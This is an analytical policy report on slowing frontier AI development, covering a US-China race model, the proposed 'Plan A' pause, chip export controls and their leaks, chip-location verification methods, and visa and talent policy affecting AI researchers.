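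The dates depend on the payoffs, which Gan chose without evidence about what governments value. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and a 10% chance under cooperation. When Gan instead used the probabilities from the takeoff simulation (80% and 2.3%), a race was so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond was not credible. Cooperation was then supportable only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race more survivable, to month 10.4. In a scenario where developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk, cooperation was supportable only until month 0.1.

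The payoffs also assume that temporarily overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff period first. If victory depends on finishing first, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, so the model cannot predict that governments would cooperate.

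### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in 2035 when it matches top human experts and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes how verification would work. Joint inspectors would control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them into audited data centres.

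The five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, but the two are not directly comparable because Gan's cheat can draw on a growing national stock of compute, while Plan A is meant to leave a cheat only a few hidden chips. In a new calculation with Gan's equations, a secret programme has 1.5% of a country's compute and uses all of it for capability research. It would take about eight years to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. If its hidden stock doubled every six months, it would take less than three years, so controlling new chips is as important as finding old ones.

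The audited chips are also a danger because a government could seize them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the pause would become unstable as compute and unused software techniques accumulated. A single defector could apply the banned techniques at once and perhaps reach superintelligence within a week, and more projects would be able to do this every year. The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down.

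*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that governments would accept this threat without rules for settling disputes before resorting to destruction. Experts might disagree about whether an AI programme had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country that depended less on AI chips might also destroy them to gain an unrelated advantage. Monitoring would also give governments access to much of what people and businesses do with AI, which could be a serious side effect. A Plan A co-author replied that research transparency and mutual deterrence would still improve on the status quo. The co-author thought surveillance would be worse under most of the project's alternative plans, but made an exception for "Plan S", which aims for a much longer delay.

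Verification also doesn't settle who would gain power from the deal. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to be unacceptable in Washington. In Gan's model, if the two countries had equal capability and compute, and a six-month lead were decisive, no agreement would be supportable at the baseline cost of monitoring. Concessions that persuade China to sign could therefore make the agreement harder to keep, unless verification also became cheaper.

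In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic preferred to restrict compute heavily and let algorithms keep improving, which the critic thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This would remove much of the growth that shortens Gan's response window, although better algorithms could still help someone cheat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is less enthusiastic about simple limits. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50% with a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are the personal estimates of someone who helped design the plan, but who still rates crude compute caps well above doing nothing.

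## What restrictions on chips have changed

Most schemes for holding back a rival, including Plan A and Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", depend on controlling specialised chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how far a government can control access to them, how developers respond and what changes as a result.

### Why regulators like compute

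*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A government can stop somebody from buying a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. And regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

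The supply chain is also narrow, so a handful of governments can affect almost every developer. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

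These are good reasons to think that governments can substantially change how much compute is available. They don't show that a change in compute has a large effect on capability, or that developers won't find ways around it.

### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

US policy has not moved steadily in one direction:

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
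| October 2023 | Extended the limits to chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | Tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but announced four months later that it would not enforce it |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
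| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips and rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license chips as powerful as the H200, but kept it for stronger chips. Sales of an approved chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number the seller ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users.

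Chinese companies also need a licence for chips they put in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this requirement to November 2023, although the government had to remind exporters of it in May 2026. But until last month, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips from a foreign owner.

The rule of November 19 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia,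 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or end the service. Some companies reacted sooner. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It is too early to see any effect on models.

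### Leaks between a chip rule and a capable model

Export rules limit the chips a developer can use, which limits the training and experiments it can run and so reduces capability. Developers have found ways to offset part of the effect at each step.

Stockpiles are the simplest way around a sales ban, since a developer can keep using the chips it already has. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800 chips for its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released both models more than a year after the United States had banned sales of the H800 to China.

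Smuggling adds to the stock. SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes some of its evidence. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap isn't due to smuggling, because China records the country of manufacture while Taiwan records the country it ships to, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The average doesn't show how many, though, and SemiAnalysis sells much of its data only to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

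Renting, which has been legal, has probably been a leak of similar size. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that relays a *South China Morning Post* report, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. Before the November rule, the forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), US officials began mapping these rentals in the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes the new rule as closing this loophole, but Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

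Domestic chips replace some of the missing imports. More efficient methods and distillation also weaken the restrictions' effect at later steps in the causal chain. Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for.

### How short of compute China is

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company documents and estimates of chip efficiency. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 74% more compute but will use more than twice as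 much power.

The comparison may make Horinger look better than it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed. But training performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented.

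But comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between two countries. If the estimates above are right, Chinese companies rent about 12 times as much compute abroad as Horinger contains, and the smuggled chips use nearly nine times as much power as it does. Foreign chips have therefore mattered far more than China's flagship domestic site, so enforcement could still reduce Chinese compute a great deal.

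Huawei also produces roughly a 25th as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's supply but still produce only about a ninth as much compute.

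American licensing decisions can change China's computing power by more than several years of its own chip production would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By that measure, chip sales are one of the upstream variables in AI development that policy can change most.

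### A large shortage of chips and a short lag in capability

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months while the controls were in force. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine as the United States closed off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Parekh is a commentator and the figures are approximate, but they are close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. The best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are now Chinese, so open-weight models lag the frontier by about the same amount.

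This is partly because the frontier moves so fast. If effective training compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, a developer with 7% of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms can train today what the leader could train 9 to 14 months ago. At that rate, halving a developer's compute sets it back only 2.4 to 3.6 months.

This calculation is rough because Chinese developers have not been limited to sites like Horinger and may divide their compute differently. Still, the observed lag of three to six months is shorter than one would expect from the chip gap alone, which is consistent with rentals, smuggling and distillation having made up much of the difference.

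Domestic chips are also starting to help, mainly with running models. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This doesn't show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on them, but using Huawei chips to serve customers can free better Nvidia chips for training.

The evidence on training is less clear. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim along with leaked remarks about DeepSeek's hardware. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

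### Less compute does not always mean less danger

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
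| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, though the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. But it broke into the whole network once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days, after which nobody could recall the model. A closed model with twice the skill may be less dangerous than an open one if its developer can watch for misuse and cut off attackers.

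The effect of chip controls therefore depends on the kind of danger. For cyberattacks, a lag of a few months gives defenders that much longer to fix their software. For loss of control, Gan's two-country model suggests that a slower follower can help a great deal, but mainly if the leader uses the extra time for safety research. If the controls encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly, they could increase misuse even while they slow progress.

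### Whether controls pushed China towards open models

Jin and colleagues looked for signs of that last effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts to use or modify. They compared activity in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

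Around these events, forks of large language model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the China-associated data and by 0.012 in the US-associated data. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly restricted advanced compute. Jin and colleagues also compared these repositories with ones unrelated to language models, to control for general changes in GitHub use by each country's developers.

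The study identifies countries crudely, assigning every fork made in the first 18 hours of the day to China and every fork made in the remaining six to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" forks include those made during the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The longer window would also produce a larger absolute rise if interest grew by the same percentage everywhere. If activity were spread evenly over the day, the window's length would explain a threefold difference, but the observed difference is twelvefold.

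Other events around the same time are a more serious problem. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls. The release gave Chinese developers a reason to copy language model code that month regardless of the controls. A comparison with other kinds of software can't remove this confounder, because a new language model mostly affects interest in language models. With only four events in the average, one such coincidence can change it a lot.

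The study's other main finding is that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency after the 2022 controls, with more papers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices. But the study measures the difference between the number of such papers from China and from America, not their share of each country's AI papers. If China's efficiency papers doubled from 100 to 200 while America's grew from 100 to 150, the difference would rise by 50 even if their share stayed the same in both countries. Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, so some of the apparent shift is probably due to that growth. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and made efficient language models a popular subject everywhere.

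Jin and colleagues rightly describe their results as associations, because the study can't show how many of the forks, papers or open models would have appeared without the controls. It is plausible that developers who fear losing access to American technology will prefer models they can run themselves, but the Chinese government was already encouraging open development in 2015.

### What falling costs do to fixed thresholds

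Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips weakens as AI becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

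Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, and some from better software and smaller models. If it all came from software, the 760 H100s that Chinese customers can rent without triggering the new rule would do as much work after one year as nearly 10,000 can do now. The true figure is smaller, but the threshold will still permit more work every year unless officials lower it.

The 13-fold figure describes the cost of using AI, so it doesn't apply directly to limits on training. The relevant rate for those limits is the two- to sixfold annual improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could take between 2.8 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's threshold. Distillation can reduce the number of operations further.

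Regulators who want to catch every model with a certain dangerous skill have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and it will cover more and more harmless projects. If they want to cover only the few most advanced developers, they have to raise it as those developers spend more. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, which would serve the second aim but undermine the first. The Act allows updates but has no formula for them.

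Eventually a capability no longer needs a data centre. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Chip controls can delay the spread of a particular capability but are unlikely to prevent it for long.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Better verification could restore some of the leverage that smuggling and rentals have removed. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review ten methods that governments could introduce within about a year. They rate three as highly effective for establishing where chips are: on-site inspections, random requests to return chips, and measurements of response time.

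Inspections are expensive, and people can deceive inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, and one member posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

In a random return request, officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips to China, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. These requests would also be cheaper than sending inspectors, although the embassies would need staff trained to recognise fakes.

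The third method uses the speed of signals to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is tiny compared with chipmakers' profits. Nvidia is developing a version of this method. The system can't track chips in transit or in storage, and a smuggler could try to mislead it with unusually fast connections or by taking over one of the servers.

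All three methods would miss a rented chip, because a chip that never leaves Malaysia will pass every location test even while a Chinese developer trains a model on it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. They rate checking whether a customer's stated purpose fits its business as less effective. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing.

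Treaties would also require ways to verify compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods need years of research. Countries could also cheat by spreading a training run across many small sites. Meters built into chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for enough of them to come into use. By then, other countries may have their own suppliers, and the supply chain may no longer be narrow enough for the idea to work. For the next year or two, audits of cloud companies probably matter more than new chip technology, since the law now restricts chip rentals but officials have few ways to monitor them.

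### Whether the controls slowed or spurred Chinese AI

Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips are the best evidence that the controls have slowed China. They would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia's products or rent them abroad if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand even in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations in January 2026 because of the compute gap.

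People who think the controls have backfired point to what China has built since 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a series of efficient open models from China, and Chinese chips that run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. It suggests that the centre of AI development could eventually move to China. A guaranteed domestic market also gives Huawei money and experience it would have struggled to get while competing with Nvidia.

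China was already trying to become self-reliant before the controls, which weakens the argument that they backfired. Self-reliance was a national priority in its plan for 2016 to 2020, and work on domestic chips began years before the current boom. China narrowed the gap in capability after 2022, but that doesn't show that the controls helped. It might have narrowed the gap faster with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

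Both effects could still be real, since the shortage was immediate and a domestic industry takes years to build. On current evidence, the controls have greatly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers and have probably set their capabilities back by some months. The domestic production spurred by the controls has not come close to replacing the missing chips, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that it won't by 2028. Nobody has good evidence about the 2030s, when a stronger Chinese chip industry could leave the United States with much less leverage than it has now.

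The November 2026 changes should reveal more than the earlier ones because they target several leaks at once. If Chinese models fall to nine or more months behind during 2027, those leaks were probably sustaining much of their progress. If the lag stays at three to six months, either enforcement has failed or better methods matter more than chips, and telling which would require data on how much compute Chinese developers used. But American companies are also making distillation harder, so even a clear increase in the lag wouldn't show how much of the increase was due to chips.

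## What is known about moving researchers between countries, companies and safety work

Someone has to decide what to run on chips, so governments and funders also try to influence researchers. "Talent" policy usually combines efforts to change three separate things: how many researchers there are, where they work, and what they work on.

| Lever | Path to AI outcomes | Why people dispute its sign |
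|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Training → more ideas and experiments → capability and safety knowledge | Both grow, and capability may grow faster |
| Where they work | Visas and job offers → a country's or company's share of talent → its lead over rivals | A leader can spend a longer lead on caution or on racing |
| What they work on | Funding and persuasion → hours spent on safety → safety knowledge | Some safety methods also make better products, and leaving a company may weaken its safety team |

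If the number of AI researchers rose by a tenth and the newcomers split between capability and safety research in the same proportion as existing researchers, the balance between the two would stay the same. But dangerous systems would probably arrive sooner, which would leave governments less time to prepare.

Changing where researchers work has a similar problem, because a leader may not use a longer lead for safety research. Attracting a rival's best researchers could therefore make the world safer, or it could just make the dangerous stage of AI development arrive sooner.

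### What visa lotteries can measure

The best evidence on any of these levers comes from the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, which lets a company hire a foreign graduate for three years, renewable once. Companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster and innovate more than others, but Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, conclude that other differences between the companies explain this. Company quality is a confounder, since good companies both want foreign specialists and do well.

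A lottery removes this confounder. The law caps new H-1B visas for companies at 85,000 a year, and in several years the government received too many applications within days and drew winners at random. In the language of causal graphs, the draw cuts the arrow from a company's quality to its supply of foreign workers. (Since the lottery for fiscal year 2027, better-paid jobs have had up to four entries each, so future studies will have to compare jobs at the same wage level.)

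Small companies are the most useful to study. If 60% of applications win, a company with two applications has a 16% chance of getting nobody and a 36% chance of getting both people. A company with 100 applications will nearly always get between 50 and 70 people, so chance produces too little variation to learn much from.

Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, used start-ups that applied for 2.5 visas on average in the lotteries for fiscal years 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015. They first checked that the share of applications a start-up won was unrelated to its earlier characteristics, as it should be in a fair draw. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the start-up did better over the next three years:

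- Its chance of raising outside money rose by 4.4 percentage points, a tenth of the usual rate.
- Its chance of a stock market listing or a sale to another company rose by 1.4 points, or 14% of the usual rate.

Patents also rose by 5.8%. The funding effect was concentrated among start-ups whose applicants earned well above the standard wage for the job, which suggests that the start-ups gained from the applicants' skill and not just from cheap labour.

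Doran and colleagues studied the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 and got a very different result. In their data, winning one more visa displaced about 1.5 other workers at the company and had at most a modest effect on innovation. Dimmock and colleagues object that those lotteries covered only applications filed on the last day before the cap was full, about 150 visas in 2006. A company that badly needed somebody would have applied earlier. The objection is a good one, but it comes from a rival team, and Doran and colleagues report that broader data on American companies are consistent with their result.

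Both findings may be right for different employers. A large company can often find someone else to do an ordinary job, while a start-up that needs one particular specialist may not be able to.

Neither study directly measures the effect of a national policy. Some of the money that went to lottery winners might otherwise have gone to losers. If so, more visas for everybody would raise total funding by less than the comparison suggests.

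### Jobs that move abroad

A multinational that can't bring a worker to the United States can hire one in another country. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa refused, and that the most globalised companies hired 0.9. Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive work moved the most.

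Glennon's 2019 draft describes the two research designs behind the result. The first uses the 2004 cut in the H-1B visa cap, which affected some companies much more than others. Glennon measured the effect on each company by comparing the number of workers it asked for with the number of visas it received. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports that companies dependent on H-1B workers increased their foreign employment 27% more than less dependent ones did. The second design uses the visa lotteries and finds an effect in the same direction.

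How much this undoes a policy's effect depends on the policy's aim. If the aim is to reduce the number of engineers working for American multinationals, refusing 100 visas reduces it by about 60, before counting any replacements hired in the United States. If the aim is to keep AI research in the United States, the jobs created abroad do not help. If the aim is to slow AI worldwide, refusing visas may do very little, because most of the people refused will still work somewhere.

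Some researchers kept out of a country will work for its competitors. Agostina Brinatti's research, as summarised by the Hoover Institution, found that when the United States tightened H-1B visa policy in 2017, many computer scientists who would have gone there joined Canadian companies instead. American computer scientists got modest raises, but employment more broadly shrank. Gaurav Khanna found a slower version of the same effect in India, where the prospect of American jobs had encouraged people to study computing and the visa cap then kept thousands of them at home. India overtook the United States in IT exports in the mid-2000s.

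Admitting immigrants can also help the countries they leave. Marta Prato found that European inventors became more productive after their collaborators emigrated to the United States, apparently because the emigrants passed on new ideas. If AI researchers behave similarly, recruiting from a rival takes away some of its staff but also spreads more ideas that help it catch up.

### Whether this applies to elite AI researchers

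The people at the centre of frontier AI differ from typical H-1B workers. Most H-1B jobs are in computing and require only a bachelor's degree. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that companies compete for a few top AI researchers by offering pay packages worth more than $100 million. These researchers may also qualify for other visas, such as the O-1A for extraordinary ability, which has no lottery.

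The offshoring result probably applies better to frontier AI developers than the start-up result does. Glennon found the largest response among the most globalised companies, and a developer with an office in London or Vancouver can give researchers there access to the same data centres. For such a company, 0.9 may be a better guess than 0.4. But Glennon also notes that researchers pass on unwritten knowledge best in person, so a researcher abroad may contribute less than one at headquarters.

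The start-up estimates are harder to apply because they describe the average small technology company before large language models. A company's success in raising money is also weak evidence about capability and no evidence about safety. A single exceptional researcher might matter far more to an AI start-up than the 5.8% increase in patents suggests, but no lottery study has tested this.

### The $100,000 visa fee

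On September 19, 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The fee did not affect most of the people who matter for frontier AI, so it was a weaker test of changing where researchers work than it first appeared.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) compares the workers subject to the fee with those exempt from it, using registrations for fiscal year 2024:

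| | Subject to the fee | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of registrations | 60% | 40% |
| Have a doctorate | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Previously held an American student visa | 3.5% | 75.7% |
| Average pay offered | $105,938 | $117,040 |

These figures imply the fee would apply to only about 16% of registrations for people with doctorates. In the model, employers would pay it for an estimated 30% to 56% of the workers it covers. Together, the fee and the new weighted lottery would raise the share of visas going to people with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%. Bloomberg Law's *Tata, Infosys Bear Brunt of Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025) likewise predicted that outsourcing and staffing companies would suffer most.

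The US$100,000 H-1B visa fee lasted less than nine months. In June 2026 a federal judge sided with 20 states and ruled that the president needed approval from Congress (Associated Press, *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). A second judge also ruled against the fee (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). The administration has formally extended the policy until September 2027 but is not collecting the money.

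Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) cites government figures showing that consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier. Companies still filled the cap for fiscal year 2027, most likely by switching to people already in the country. The new lottery rules and general uncertainty probably also discouraged applications from abroad. Forum Together campaigns against the restrictions, but a 91% fall is too large to be mainly the result of how it presented the figures.

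A replacement the government proposed in August 2026 would affect AI much more. It would charge companies $103,265 for each new worker under the cap, including foreign students who have just graduated from American universities. A frontier company could easily pay this for a researcher it wanted, but a start-up hiring its first five engineers might not be able to.

### Students and the slow supply of researchers

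Universities bring in more future AI researchers than companies do. Kraus cites an estimate that about 72% of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from outside the United States, and many of those who work in the country first came as students.

In *Brain Freeze* (April 2026), Clemens, Neufeld and Nice estimate that if a third fewer foreign science and engineering graduates entered the American workforce each year, the highly skilled technical workforce would shrink by 6.2%, and by 11.4% among people with doctorates. After a decade, the economy would lose $240 billion to $481 billion a year. They think neither Americans nor workers trained abroad would make up for much of this.

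The one-third figure is the weakest part because it rests partly on surveys, and people don't always do what they say they will. The surveys asked students what they would do if the government limited their stays, ended their right to work after graduation and gave senior workers priority for visas. Clemens and colleagues call the figure conservative. New international enrolment at American universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025, before any of those three changes had taken effect, so a fall of a third is at least believable.

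For AI, timing matters more than the size of the economic loss. A doctorate usually takes more than four years, so a student who decided against starting one in 2026 would have graduated in about 2031, three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Doctoral students do research before they graduate, so some research would be lost sooner, but changes to student visas would still affect frontier AI slowly, whether they admitted more students or fewer.

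It is also hard to tell whether the United States is now gaining or losing AI researchers. The 72% is a share of a stock, so it could stay the same for years while arrivals fell. Forum Together cites a National Science Foundation finding that about three quarters of foreign students who earned American science and engineering doctorates were still in the country five years later. This is closer to a flow, but it covers all science and engineering fields and describes people who graduated before the recent changes. A net figure would have to compare the number of AI researchers who arrived with the number who left in the same year. Without one, claims of an AI brain drain rest on indirect signs such as enrolment and individual departures.

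### Moves between companies

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked AI workers' moves between employers instead of countries. From about 535 million employment records, they identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms, then counted moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022.

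Their main measure is PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts AI workers from other companies that score highly:

PRᵢ = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σⱼ PRⱼ × wⱼᵢ/sⱼ

N is the number of companies, wⱼᵢ is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i that year, and sⱼ is the total number who left company j for any other company in the network. If ten people left a company and six joined Amazon, Amazon would receive 60% of the score that the company passes on.

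The top tenth of recruiting companies took 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, only 73% of the most central tenth of companies in AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in hiring for other kinds of workers.

Position in the network predicted performance even after accounting for headcount, though only slightly. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market-based value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for its AI workforce, other staff, assets and cash. The link with earnings was weaker and might be due to chance. Li and colleagues also found that companies whose rank jumped sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies whose rank did not.

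This doesn't show that poaching well-connected researchers makes a company more valuable. Good prospects attract both researchers and investors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and matching companies on their past can't remove a confounder that appears at the same time as the jump. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed, and ends in the year ChatGPT appeared. Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies, so the network describes AI use across the economy better than frontier development.

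### Staying at a frontier company or leaving it

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A few people had already left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

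People who leave an AI company can speak more freely, and they stop lending their reputations to a company they think is reckless. People who stay can study the most capable models before outsiders can, and may be able to object before a release. People who are alarmed about the risk do not always leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

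The effect of a safety researcher leaving a company depends largely on who replaces them. Suppose the researcher contributes 10 units of useful work a year inside the company and could contribute 5 outside it, with less access to models. If the replacement would contribute 7, the company loses 3 units and the researcher adds 5 elsewhere, so the researcher should leave. But if many colleagues leave at once and the only available replacements would contribute 3 each, every departure removes 7 units and adds 5, so it would be wrong to advise them all to leave.

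A mass departure could still be worthwhile if it made the company slow down. A slowdown seems most likely when the company needs its safety staff for something it can't skip, such as a report that a government requires before releasing a model. If the company can release the model without them, the departures may only remove the people most likely to object.

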